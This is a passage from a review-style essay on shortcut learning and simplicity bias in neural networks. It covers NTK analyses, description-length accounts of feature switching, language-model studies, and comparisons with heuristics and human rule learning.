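Another experiment tested ResNet-18 on pictures that contained a circle and a square. The colour of each shape carried information about the class, and the shape's size determined how easily the network could extract that information. The network relied more on the larger shape, even when the smaller one predicted the class better. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the objects in front of them, which may partly explain why networks rely on backgrounds.

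### Shortcuts as leading eigenfunctions

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) later challenged the assumption that examples of the same kind hardly differ. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, they studied linear networks on clustered data, where most examples belong to clusters that a shortcut separates. They found that the shortcut corresponds to one of the largest eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel (NTK), so the network learns it quickly. They also found that the shortcut can still have too much influence after training, which a difference in learning speed alone would not explain.

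Suppose 90% of the examples lie in two clusters on a horizontal axis, one for each class, and the other 10% lie in two clusters on a vertical axis. All four clusters are centred at a distance of 1 from the middle, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance within a cluster along each axis. If a share $\pi$ of the examples lies along an axis, the kernel's eigenvalue $\lambda$ for that direction and the weight $w$ that minimises the squared error are

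$$\lambda = \pi + \sigma^2, \qquad w = \frac{\pi}{\pi + \sigma^2}$$

| Variance within clusters | Weight of the majority's direction | Weight of the minority's direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 3.9 |

With tight clusters, each group's share of the training data hardly matters once the model has converged. With wide clusters, the model gives the minority's direction much less weight. The formula is the same as for ridge regression, with the variance within clusters in place of the penalty, so random differences between examples shrink the weight on the rarer pattern more. These weights are the best a linear model can have for this training mix, but they become a problem when the minority is more common in later data.

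*Don't blame Dataset Shift!* attributes shortcuts to the large margins that cross-entropy favours, and spectral decoupling is one way to control the margin. Lim and colleagues prove that as spectral decoupling's penalty on outputs grows without limit, a linear network's relative weights approach those it would learn with squared error. Those weights still favour the majority, so controlling the margin can't remove this part of the bias. In a small ReLU network with clusters of this kind, the boundary changed as the theorem predicts.

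For real images, they measured availability by how closely a set of labels aligns with the kernel's leading eigenfunctions. In a pretrained ResNet-18, labels based on the shortcut had higher availability than the true labels on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of face photographs. When they put a patch in the corner of MNIST digits as a shortcut, a bigger patch was more available. The photograph results are weaker evidence than the patch results, because the researchers set the size of the patches but chose the photographs' shortcut labels from the network's own predictions. A kernel can also align with whatever the network is learning.

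If variation within clusters strengthens the shortcut, adding noise to the inputs should do the same. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) report this in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* for MNIST digits in two colours, where colour is the shortcut. Without added noise, the network learned colour quickly, and the digit became dominant only later. Adding random noise to the pictures made the network depend more on colour, although the noise carried no information about the class.

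Smaller batches had the opposite effect. Li and colleagues derive this from a model in which training on the whole dataset at once favours the shortcut and training on small batches favours the core feature. The model assumes that the network already has separate parts for the two features, so the experiment is more convincing than the theory.

### Coarse shortcuts in texture tasks

For some real tasks, the coarse parts of an image are a poor guide to the answer. A pathologist looks at fine structure in a tissue sample, and the weave of a fabric can matter more than how the light falls on it. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* examines six such tasks, whose subjects include tissue samples, fabrics, types of ground and AI-generated images.

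The researchers split each picture into components by image frequency, removed some components from both the training and the test pictures, and trained a new network for each amount removed. Removing the lowest frequencies raised accuracy on new pictures from the same source by up to 10%. On CIFAR-10, a set of pictures of everyday objects, the gain was only 0.6%.

The researchers also removed frequencies from only the test pictures to see which ones a trained network depended on. Networks trained on complete pictures got most of their accuracy from a few low frequencies, which the researchers attribute to shading and camera effects. Networks trained on pictures without those frequencies relied on finer detail and did better.

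As with the imperfect linear feature, removing information from the input raised accuracy without any distribution shift, this time on real-world data. The size of the gain is less certain, because the researchers chose how many components to remove by maximizing accuracy on validation pictures, although they report that test accuracy followed the same pattern.

The effect was larger when test conditions differed from training conditions. Artificial fog, which alters mainly low frequencies, lowered accuracy by as much as 70% in networks trained on complete pictures. Removing low frequencies recovered up to 40%. Results with blurring were mixed because it damages the fine detail that some of the networks had learned to use. The researchers also trained networks on photographs from four kinds of surroundings, such as grass and rock, and tested them on another kind. Removing low frequencies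 raised accuracy by 8% in one test and 4% in another.

Only some large pretrained models reduced the problem, and they needed much more computation and could still be less accurate than a small network trained from scratch without the lowest frequencies.

These results show that a network can rely on coarse features in real data even when finer ones predict better. They are not direct evidence of spectral bias, because they concern frequencies in the image rather than frequencies of the function the network learns.

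### Whether the ignored feature is still there

The randomisation test measures what affects a network's output. A feature could fail this test and still be present in the hidden layers, if the last layer gives it too little weight. In that case, retraining only the last layer on data where the shortcut doesn't work could get the network to use the feature, with much less computation than training a new network. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson made the strongest version of this claim in the title of a 2023 paper, *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*.

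The evidence is mixed on whether networks still learn the features they ignore. In the experiment with digits and bright pixels, Dragutinović and colleagues could read both features from the last hidden layer, whichever one the network followed. But in the theorem of Shah and colleagues, the weights on the slab hardly move from their starting values, so retraining the last layer would have little learned information about the slab to use.

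Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured how much of the damage is in the hidden layers. They divide a network into a feature extractor and a classifier, and train one copy on clean data and another on data with a shortcut. They then train a new clean classifier on top of the extractor that learned from the shortcut data. The extra error caused by the shortcut splits into two parts:

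$$\underbrace{E_{\text{shortcut}} - E_{\text{new classifier}}}_{\text{recovered}} \;+\; \underbrace{E_{\text{new classifier}} - E_{\text{clean}}}_{\text{forgotten}}$$

Suppose the clean network misclassifies 10% of clean test pictures, the network trained with the shortcut misclassifies 30%, and giving the second network a new classifier lowers its error rate to 18% (invented figures). The new classifier removes 12 of the 20 extra percentage points of error. The other 8 remain because the extractor doesn't provide information that it would have provided after clean training.

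Tsoy and Konstantinov applied this to four kinds of network, divided into groups of layers in different ways, using Waterbirds, CelebA and CIFAR-10 pictures with a digit in the corner as a shortcut. No single group of layers accounted for the whole effect. Early layers contributed mainly by encoding the shortcut, and deep layers mainly by forgetting core features. The pattern varied so much between datasets and types of network that they doubt whether one layer-by-layer remedy can work for all cases.

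The clean classifier trains alongside the extractor, not after it, so the experiment is not an exact test of last-layer retraining. The result still makes it unlikely that the problem is always in the last layer. How much retraining can recover must depend on how much information the deep layers have lost. Retraining also requires knowing what the shortcut is, or at least having data in which it fails.

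### Shortcut saturation

When a shortcut fits every training example, gradient starvation leaves the network with nothing more to learn. If the shortcut fits only most of them, the exceptions still produce large errors. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) argue that these errors can eventually make a network stop relying on the shortcut, and that a stronger shortcut can make this more likely.

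Chou and Hoang trained small Transformers to classify the sum of five whole numbers from 0 to 19 as odd or even. The shortcut was to check whether the largest number was odd or even. They varied the share of training examples in which this shortcut gave the right answer, then tested the networks on 2,048 examples in which it always gave the wrong one. A run counted as successful if the network got every test example right at some point. The table shows the share of the 30 runs that succeeded for each setting.

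| Training examples that fit the shortcut | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 70% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |

The larger networks did best with the most unbalanced data, and the smaller ones did worst. When the shortcut was the first number instead of the largest, the larger networks had the same success rates at 50% and 90%.

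Chou and Hoang call their explanation shortcut saturation. The network soon classifies the examples that fit the shortcut with high confidence, so their gradients fade, as they do in gradient starvation. In the larger networks, the exceptions produced about 17 times as much gradient as the other examples at the end of training on the most unbalanced data. In the smallest networks they produced about 9 times as much, but none of those networks learned the sum. So even with a strong signal from the exceptions, a network can fail to learn the sum if it can't use that signal.

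A common remedy is to discard examples from the majority until the shortcut is no longer informative. For the larger networks, this would have meant moving from the best setting to the worst. Chou and Hoang did not test methods that give the exceptions more weight without discarding any examples.

These measurements are correlations, so another explanation is possible. When the shortcut is right 50% of the time, it doesn't help predict the label, and the network has to learn the parity of the sum without a simpler feature to guide it, which is hard for gradient descent. An informative shortcut may help the network learn to tell odd numbers from even ones before it learns to combine them. In a related task with three possible answers, the larger networks succeeded in 93% of runs when the shortcut was right less often than chance, in 90% when it was right more often, and in none when it was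 right exactly as often as chance. Both explanations fit this result, because a shortcut that is right less often than chance is also informative.

With stronger weight decay, 21 of the 30 larger networks reached a perfect score on the most unbalanced data, but 15 of those later went back to relying almost entirely on the shortcut.

Exceptions in the training data do not always make a network learn the better feature. A network that relies on the shortcut still makes errors on them, but it can reduce those errors by memorising the exceptions instead. Shah and colleagues' networks mostly memorised the examples they couldn't classify with the linear feature. The Waterbirds network classified every exception correctly in training but still relied on the background with new pictures.

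## How the amount of data decides which feature is learned

In the Waterbirds training set, 240 of the 4,795 pictures contradict the background rule. A network could learn enough about birds to label them correctly, but it would need a more complicated function to fit only 5% of the labels. Marty and colleagues argue that whether a network learns this function depends on the size of the training set, and they predict the size at which it should switch from one feature to another.

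### Model cost and data cost

Suppose we want to send the labels to someone who already has the pictures, using as few bits as possible. We could send a model, then the information needed to correct its predictions. The description length is the total number of bits sent, and the minimum description length principle is to prefer the model with the smallest description length. If a model gives the correct label a probability of $q$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 q$ bits. That is 0.07 bits for a probability of 0.95 and 4.3 bits for a probability of 0.05.

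A background rule that is 95% confident therefore needs 0.29 bits per label on average, or about 1,370 bits for the whole Waterbirds training set. A perfect bird rule needs no bits for the labels, so its total is shorter as long as its description is less than 1,370 bits longer than the background rule's. With ten times as many pictures in the same mix, the limit would be 13,700 bits.

In general, the total cost of a model $p$ is

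$$L(p) + N\,d(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model, $N$ is the number of training labels, and $d(p)$ is the excess cost per label. The excess is measured against the true probabilities, because noisy labels cost something under any model. Marty and colleagues propose that training produces roughly the model with the smallest total. If a prior halves with every extra bit of description, this is also the most probable model given the data.

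The numbers in the next table are invented for illustration. The full model uses both the robust feature and cues specific to an environment, such as signs of where someone took the picture.

| Model | Model cost (bits) | Excess per label (bits) | Total at $N$ = 500 | Total at $N$ = 5,000 | Total at $N$ = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 100 | 0.30 | 250 | 1,600 | 15,100 |
| Robust feature | 500 | 0.10 | 550 | 1,000 | 5,500 |
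| Full model | 2,500 | 0 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

Two models have the same total cost when the number of labels, $N$, equals the difference in their model costs divided by the difference in their excess costs. This is 400/0.2 = 2,000 labels for the shortcut and the robust feature, and 2,000/0.1 = 20,000 labels for the robust feature and the full model. The robust feature has the lowest total cost only between these two sizes.

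Such a range need not exist. If the robust feature took more than 1,700 bits to describe, it would never give the shortest total description, and the learner would go straight from the shortcut to the full model at 8,000 labels. With two equally common classes, a plain list of the labels takes one bit per label. For fewer than about 143 labels, this list is shorter than even encoding them with the shortcut, so memorising is the best compression available.

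### When more data helps and when it harms

Marty and colleagues distinguish two scenarios. In one, a simple shortcut competes with a more complicated but more predictive robust feature. More data helps the network learn the robust feature, because the shortcut's mistakes add up until encoding them takes more bits than describing the robust feature would. The network needs more data to switch if the robust feature is much more complicated, and less if the shortcut is often wrong. Collecting data from more varied environments can make the shortcut wrong more often.

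If the shortcut is never wrong in training, no amount of data will make the network switch to a more complex feature. This fits the main experiments of Shah and colleagues, but their networks also ignored the slab features when the linear feature was imperfect, which is harder to explain. Either the training set was still too small for using a slab to shorten the overall description, or gradient descent failed to find the shorter description. Repeating the experiment with much more data could help tell these explanations apart.

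In the other scenario, the robust feature is the simple one. The network could instead learn a more complex model that also identifies which environment an example comes from. This model predicts better as long as the environments stay the same, but it can fail in a new one. Limited data keeps the network from learning it, because the small gain in accuracy doesn't yet outweigh the added complexity.

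This is a less-is-more effect in the amount of data. Going from 10,000 to 50,000 examples would make the learner in the table less accurate in a new environment, even if the extra examples were free and training ran to completion. The effect therefore differs from the advantage of small datasets in Paren's experiments, which came from faster optimisation. What the full model has learned about the training environments is correct, so it is not overfitting. The extra data would improve its predictions if future examples came from the same environments in the same mix.

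### Estimating description length by prequential coding

Testing these predictions requires a numerical value for $L(p)$. Listing a network's weights would take far too many bits. The networks in this experiment have about 850,000 weights, which take up 27 million bits at standard precision, whatever function they compute.

Marty and colleagues instead use prequential coding, which Blier and Ollivier applied to deep networks in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018). *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains it with a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob. Both have the inputs and identical untrained networks, but only Alice has the labels. She encodes the first label using the network's prediction, so the more probable the label is under that prediction, the fewer bits it takes. Bob decodes the label, and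 both train their networks on it in exactly the same way. They repeat this for each remaining label, after which Bob has all the labels and a copy of the trained network, without Alice having sent any weights.

Blier and Ollivier used the method to encode the labels of 60,000 MNIST digits in 4,100 bits, whereas a plain list of the labels takes about 199,000.

Some of these bits are needed because the network has to learn, and the rest because even the final network can't predict the labels perfectly. The first part is the total minus the number of bits the labels would have taken if Alice and Bob had used the final network from the start. In the following invented example, the final network needs 0.1 bits per label.

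| Labels | Cost per label (bits) | Excess over the final network (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 1.0 | 90 |
| 101 to 500 | 0.5 | 160 |
| 501 to 2,000 | 0.2 | 150 |
| After 2,000 | 0.1 | 0 |

The estimated description length is the sum of the last column, 400 bits. If the network had reached its final accuracy after the first 100 labels, the estimate would be 90 bits. By this measure, a feature is simple if a network can learn it from few examples. Retraining after every label would take too long, so Marty and colleagues trained new networks only at certain training-set sizes, spaced further and further apart.

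The bits Alice sends encode only the labels, not the network, but Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that the excess is, on average, an upper limit on the bits needed to describe the trained weights. The proof requires that the network fits the training data well but doesn't memorise it so thoroughly that the labels could be recovered from the weights. An upper limit can be far above the true value, and *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) recommends prequential coding only as a starting point for estimating a similar quantity "crudely".

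The result also depends on whether the final network's loss is measured on the training labels or on new examples. Yang and colleagues use the training labels, so a network that memorised random labels would have a large excess. Donoway and colleagues use new examples, where memorising random labels doesn't help, so the excess is close to zero. Marty and colleagues also use new examples, so their estimates include what a network learns about a feature but not the exceptions it memorises.

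### Coloured digits with watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested their predictions on pictures of handwritten digits, which the network had to classify as below 5 or at least 5. Each picture belonged to one of two environments. In one environment, digits below 5 were green and the rest were red, and in the other the colours were reversed.

In the experiment on competition between a shortcut and a robust feature, 75% of the pictures came from one environment. Colour therefore gave the right answer 75% of the time, while the shape of the digit was always right. Colour was a simple feature, but because of its errors, encoding the labels with it still took 0.81 bits per label.

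For the competition between a robust feature and a full model, they divided the pictures equally between the environments, which made colour useless on its own. They also flipped 15% of the labels before colouring the digits, so the shape predicted the label correctly only 85% of the time. They then replaced the last column of pixels with a watermark, drawn at random from 50 patterns assigned to the picture's environment. The watermark identifies the environment, which determines what the colour means, so watermark and colour together predict the label perfectly, but the network has to memorise 100 patterns to use them.

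The researchers then predicted the switching point and separately measured it. To predict it, they trained networks on pictures in which they had shuffled every feature except one, so the networks could learn only that feature. They estimated each network's description length by prequential coding and its code length per label on the original data, then calculated which feature gave the shortest total code at each $N$. To measure the switching point, they trained new networks on the original pictures with different values of $N$. They tested reliance on each feature much as Shah and colleagues had, by shuffling it across the test pictures and recording how much accuracy fell. They located the switch at the $N$ where shuffling one feature began to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the other.

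In the first case, the networks switched from colour to shape. In the second, they relied most on shape at intermediate dataset sizes, then switched to the watermark. When the researchers varied the reliability of the features and the number of watermarks, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. Networks switched to shape sooner when colour was less reliable, and to the watermark sooner when shape was less reliable. More watermark patterns delayed the switch to the watermark, as the formula implies, although one figure caption in the paper gives the opposite.

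*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes a similar change in Transformers. When the training data contained few different tasks, longer training moved the networks from a general solution to a more complicated one that memorised the tasks. Networks with wider layers came closer to memorising, which suggests that the penalty for complexity depends on the network as well as the feature.

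### Limits of the compression account

The calculation predicts sudden switches because it considers models that each use a separate set of features. The real networks changed gradually and combined features near the switching point. Most real tasks have several partly reliable features, so a mixture of them may be the best model by this calculation at every dataset size.

The compression account also assumes that a feature is equally hard to learn whatever else is in the data. Chou and Hoang's results suggest otherwise, since their larger Transformers learned to tell odd sums from even ones more often when the shortcut was more reliable. Under the compression account, a more reliable shortcut should have made the sum less worth learning. One possible explanation is that the shortcut helped the networks learn the sum. If so, estimating each feature's difficulty separately would miss this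 effect.

Measuring simplicity by ease of learning isn't circular here, because the researchers measured each feature on its own and then predicted what would happen when features competed. But *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) points out that the code length depends on the learning method, and that a full description of the data would have to include the method too. For example, parity would have a very long code under a network that can't learn it, even though a short program can compute it.

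Because the predictions start from how fast networks learn each feature, a simpler theory could do nearly as well. Perhaps a network just uses whichever feature currently gives it better predictions. The two theories differ, for example, when the feature in the table of invented label costs competes with a shortcut that the network learns at once, at 0.6 bits per label. The harder feature gives better predictions after 100 labels, so the simpler theory puts the switch there. The compression account puts it at 500 labels, when the harder feature's total bits, counted from the first label, fall below the shortcut's. A high correlation between predicted and observed sizes can't settle which theory is right, because the two switching points would tend to rise and fall together. The�closeness of the predicted sizes to the observed ones in absolute terms is better evidence for the compression account.

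Bayesian theories of neural networks also predict switches, but with a different penalty. In singular learning theory, which *Math for AI safety* (2026) introduces, the penalty for complexity grows with the logarithm of the number of examples instead of staying fixed. For an ordinary statistical model with ten parameters, it is $5 \ln N$, which rises from 35 to 46 as $N$ goes from 1,000 to 10,000. The penalty for a poor fit grows tenfold over the same range, so more data still favours more accurate models. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) also predicts that the preferred solution jumps at critical sample sizes. According to *Math for AI safety*, it is an open question whether this theory predicts the solutions that gradient descent selects.

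The experiment was small. The pictures were 32 by 32 pixels, and the networks had only two hidden layers, because prequential coding requires training many networks. There seems to be no independent replication yet.

### Pretrained language models

Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining, which exposes a network to a large amount of general data before it learns a particular task, reduces the number of bits needed to describe robust features. They did not test this. If pretraining shortened the robust feature's description from 500 bits to 200 in the three-model example, the network would abandon the shortcut after 500 labels instead of 2,000. But pretraining could also shorten the full model's description. If that fell from 2,500 bits to 800 as well, the robust feature would lose its advantage at 6,000 labels instead of 20,000.

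Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, studied how the amount of pretraining data affects which features the language model RoBERTa relies on. They trained it further on sentences where a grammatical feature, such as the form of the main verb, gave the same answer as a superficial one, such as whether "the" came before "a". They then tested it on sentences where the two disagreed. Models pretrained on relatively few words could learn the grammatical features when nothing else predicted the label, but they relied on the superficial ones when both did. Only the version pretrained on about 30 billion words relied on grammar with some regularity. This is expected if pretraining gradually shortens the descriptions of grammatical features relative to superficial ones, although the researchers did not measure description lengths.

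Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, gave language models 20 tasks of telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, each with a shortcut such as sentence length. They measured how easy the shortcut and the correct feature were by estimating their description lengths with prequential coding. They then added counterexamples to the training data until the model solved the task almost perfectly. The easier the correct feature was relative to the shortcut, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, but −0.50 for GPT-2. When the correct feature was the easier one, models could learn it without any counterexamples.

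The same researchers also found a weakness in the measure when they tested it on artificial sequences. The hardest feature, whether the first and last numbers were equal, had an estimated length of about 398,000 bits, although listing the 200,000 labels would have taken only 200,000 bits. The estimate was so high because networks trained on the first few blocks had overfitted and made confident mistakes about the next ones, which took many bits to correct.

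Lovering and colleagues varied the share of counterexamples, not the size of the training set, so their result concerns the excess cost per label more than $N$. The post *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separates the two in experiments on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. When the model learned to distinguish Spanish code from English prose, for example, it classified new passages by language rather than by whether they contained code. Adding counterexamples could correct such preferences, and the effect depended on their number rather than their share of the data.

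The compression account implies nearly the same thing. If 100 of 1,000 examples contradict a shortcut, encoding the shortcut's mistakes takes about 470 bits. With the same 100 counterexamples among 10,000 examples, this rises only to about 810 bits, but with 1,000 counterexamples, which keeps their share at 10%, it rises to about 4,700. The link to compression is an inference that the post doesn't make. Its author warns that at least one of the conclusions is probably wrong, because AI tools ran most of the experiments and nobody reviewed the code in detail.

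## Whether simplicity bias is a less-is-more effect

Take-the-best and tallying sometimes predict better because they ignore information. To claim that simplicity bias does the same for neural networks, one needs four premises:

1. Networks prefer simple functions.
2. Because of this preference, they leave predictive information unused.
3. Leaving it unused lowers their error on new cases, even when computation is free.
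4. It does so because the preference fits the environment.

Someone who accepts only the first two ends up with the rival view, that the preference produces fragile shortcuts.

### Simple patterns and common patterns

Most standard networks are biased towards simple functions by several measures, although the strength of the bias depends on the activation function and the optimiser. *Position* (2026), which argues that AI researchers should study how networks change during training, describes another measure, the complexity of the statistics a network learns from its data. Networks trained with SGD first learn how the class averages differ, then how the inputs vary together, and only later more intricate statistics. Language models likewise learn early which word tends to follow which.

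The same paper raises the possibility that networks prefer patterns that are frequent in their training data, rather than simple ones, which would undermine the first premise. The frequent patterns may be simple only because simple patterns are common in nature, or because of how people collect data.

Frequency can't be the whole explanation. In the synthetic data of Shah and colleagues, every example contained the linear feature and all 49 slab features, yet the networks used only the linear one. Networks also favour compressible functions before they have seen any data. But nobody controls how often each pattern occurs in ordinary photographs or text, so frequency could explain much of what networks learn first from them.

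### What networks and heuristics leave out

When take-the-best makes a decision, it relies on a single cue and ignores the remaining ones, even if they would be informative together (*Free Energy Heuristics*, 2026). It also ignores the size of the difference on that cue (*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, 2026). But to rank the cues beforehand, it has to evaluate all of them.

A network, by contrast, processes the whole input every time, and its bias affects what it learns during training. A Waterbirds classifier that relied only on the background would still process the bird's pixels, so a simple function can still take a lot of computation. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) notes that larger models are often biased toward simpler solutions, but that achieving simplicity this way takes a lot of computation and memory. It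 calls simplicity more of a "design goal" than a bias.

This difference doesn't refute the second premise, because less-is-more effects can also come from ignoring cue weights or dependencies between cues, and both are omissions in learning. A network that learns almost nothing about a predictive feature also leaves information unused.

But when the preferred cue is uninformative, take-the-best moves on to the next cue. Shah and colleagues' networks did not switch to another feature in the examples where the linear feature carried no information, although a rule that used any one of the slab features there would have been right every time.

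That comparison gives the rule an advantage, because it assumes that someone has already extracted the slab feature and presented it as a cue. The usual accuracy tests of heuristics supply cues in this form, but a network has to construct its features from the raw input, and some are much harder to construct than others. Availability, which strongly influences networks, therefore has no real counterpart in those tests.

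### Whether leaving information out lowers error

The best evidence for the third premise is an experiment by Mingard and colleagues, in which a stronger preference for simple functions led to fewer errors on simple targets. Saving effort can't explain this advantage, because the network with the stronger preference and the one with the weaker preference both trained until they fitted the data.

However, both networks also received the same information and differed only in their priors. Gigerenzer's definition requires that the more accurate strategy use only part of the information that the other uses, and it is hard to say which part the more strongly biased network left out. Parpart and colleagues found that intermediate priors predicted better than the heuristics, so even heuristics may succeed because they have a suitable prior rather than because they ignore information.

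This explanation suits networks even better, because their preference for simplicity is usually soft. Marty and colleagues found that networks switch to a more complex feature when there is enough data to justify it, whereas tallying weights every cue equally no matter how much data there is.

Early stopping is closer to a less-is-more effect. In Rahaman and colleagues' experiment with high-frequency noise, further training eventually made predictions worse, and would have done so even with unlimited computing time. The definition allows for other methods that do as well, so it would be too strict to exclude early stopping on the grounds that it amounts to a prior, as ridge regression does.

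Removing some information tests more directly whether ignoring it helps. Shah and colleagues' networks did better without the imperfect linear feature, and networks in texture tasks did better without the lowest image frequencies. Both improvements occurred without a distribution shift.

These are less-is-more effects in networks, but they count against the third premise. The additional information did harm because the networks relied on it too much, probably due to their preference for the simple feature. Take-the-best itself ignores the information that would do harm, whereas here the researchers had to remove it.

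### Validity and scale

The fourth premise is that the preference fits the environment. Take-the-best adapts to each environment by ranking cues by their validity. A small calculation shows the criterion gradient descent uses to rank them.

Suppose a linear model has two cues. Cue $i$ has the value $+s_i$ or $-s_i$, where $s_i$ is its scale, and its sign matches the label ($+1$ or $-1$) with probability $v_i$, its validity. The average product of the cue and the label is then $s_i(2v_i-1)$. If the weights start at zero and the loss is half the mean squared error, one step of size $\epsilon$ gives the cue a weight of $\epsilon s_i(2v_i-1)$. Its contribution to the output is this weight times its value, which has the size

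$$\epsilon\, s_i^2\,(2v_i-1)$$

The scale appears squared because it affects both how fast the weight grows and how much the weight then changes the output.

| Cue | Validity | Scale | Contribution divided by $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.008 |
| Strong | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |

The strong cue contributes about 60 times as much as the faint cue, so the model follows it whenever the two disagree, although the faint cue is more often right. If both had a scale of 1, the faint cue would contribute 0.8 and the strong cue 0.5, and the model would follow the more valid cue, as take-the-best does.

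The order can change with further training. In the next table, the two cues are assumed to make their errors independently. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size.

| Training time | Contribution of the faint cue | Contribution of the strong cue | Accuracy on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.32 | 75% |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.48 | 75% |
| 100 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 90% |

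The faint cue overtakes the strong one at about time 83. Until then, the model would do better without the strong cue, since a model with only the faint cue is 90% accurate from the first step.

The linear model eventually corrects itself because it can give the faint cue a large weight. This fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that trained linear models are nearly unbiased, while networks with a hidden layer of ReLUs are not. In their theorem about ReLU networks, a feature's influence depends on its amplification multiplied by the distance of its class averages from zero. With the normally distributed features they used, that distance is 1.28 for a predictivity of 0.9 and 0.67 for a predictivity of 0.75. The better feature therefore has more influence only if the other is less than 1.9 times as strong, and in the example above the other is ten times as strong.

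Random variation in the inputs can make the bias permanent even in a linear model. Suppose half of the examples have a strong feature of scale 1 and the other half have a faint feature of scale 0.1, with a variance of 0.01 within each group. If the correct output is 1, Lim and colleagues' formula gives the fully trained model an average output of 0.98 for examples with the strong feature but only 0.33 for those with the faint one.

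Ranking cues by something other than validity can be reasonable. Tallying doesn't use validity, and it works well when the cues are about equally good. A preference for strong features would likewise suit environments where strong features are usually the valid ones. But nothing in gradient descent tests whether this is true before the network starts to rely on strong features.

### Adaptation by the people who design networks

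People may do this checking instead. They keep the architectures and ways of preparing data that work and abandon those that don't, which is a form of adaptation to the environment. For example, they routinely rescale the columns of a table to have the same spread. In the example with two cues, this alone would make the model follow the more valid cue from the first step.

Activation functions have a similar history. Teney and colleagues say that researchers settled on ReLUs largely by trying to do well on vision tasks, which would explain why ReLUs suit image classification. This is the best defence of the fourth premise, because ecological rationality concerns whether a strategy fits its environment, regardless of who made it fit.

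The defence is weaker for tasks that had little influence on the designs. Teney and colleagues also tested 22 algorithmic tasks, such as adding two numbers and giving the remainder after division by 13. ReLU networks averaged 19.9% accuracy, while networks with a single activation function learned from all the tasks averaged 61.5%. Networks with an activation function learned for only one task averaged 54.0% across the set, so the improvement didn't depend on tailoring the function to each task.

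They also trained networks on collages of a handwritten digit and a CIFAR-10 picture, either of which was enough to predict the label. ReLU networks relied on the digit and did no better than chance when only the picture was informative. A different activation function could make networks rely more on the picture, but with enough training these networks went back to relying mainly on the simpler features.

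Designers also usually judge a network by its accuracy on data from the same source as the training data. A shortcut that works on both sets passes this test, so choosing designs this way does little to discourage it. Photographs have no easy equivalent of rescaling, because the bird and the background are not separate columns that someone could put on the same scale.

The fourth premise is therefore plausible for ordinary image classification, where decades of selection may have produced a good fit, but much less plausible for networks in general.

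### People and networks learning the same rule

People also tend to learn simple rules first, so they can be compared directly with networks. In *From simple to complex*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 87 people to sort pictures of bees into good and bad by wing length, body pattern and number of legs. A rule based on one of these features did better than chance but could not classify every bee correctly. The researchers inferred which rule each person was using from their answers, and trained small ReLU networks on the same classifications.

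Both people and networks first learned the bees that fitted a simple rule. As learning continued, the functions they used became more sensitive, meaning that the answer changed more readily when one feature changed. In a later test with one feature hidden, people tended to rely on the same features as they had during learning. This last result comes from only 20 people, whom the researchers selected because they had learned a particular kind of problem well.

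A larger study, *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), gave 207 people 240 trials each and trained a separate network on each person's exact sequence. One feature classified six of the eight pictures correctly, and the other two were exceptions. Some people saw more exceptions as training went on, some saw fewer, and the rest saw a constant mixture, but everyone saw each picture equally often overall.

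| Exceptions during training | People who learned the rule and exceptions | Networks that did | People who used only the rule | Networks that did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing | 65.3% | 51.4% | 22.2% | 19.4% |
| Constant | 44.4% | 41.3% | 30.2% | 39.7% |
| Decreasing | 19.4% | 29.2% | 56.9% | 58.3% |

The overall percentages are similar partly because the researchers chose the networks' learning rate, internal noise and rate of random answers to match people's average accuracy. The benefit of introducing exceptions gradually is more robust, since it appeared in the networks under 34 of the 35 combinations of settings they tried.

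The three features had the same scale in the networks' inputs, and only the feature used in the simple rule was informative by itself. Learning it first therefore follows the order of validity, as in the calculation with equal scales. The simple rule was right 75% of the time and the full rule was always right, so the people and networks that stopped at the simple rule were less accurate. The task had no noise that might have made the simple rule a better guide to new cases. In this study, people and networks shared a preference for simplicity, but there was no less-is-more effect.

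It also suggests why an early preference can be hard to reverse. When a network stops responding to a feature, the gradients for that feature become weak, so the network relearns it slowly. Rubruck and colleagues describe something similar in people, who can fail for hundreds of trials to notice that a colour they had learned to ignore now predicts the answer perfectly. Take-the-best avoids this problem if its validities are up to date, because it keeps the lower-ranked cues available.

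### A preference for simple explanations

People and networks differed in an experiment on choosing between explanations. In *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making*, Piasini, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed people ten dots and two shapes, such as a point and a line. The dots were scattered around a hidden location on one of the shapes, and people had to say which shape the location was on.

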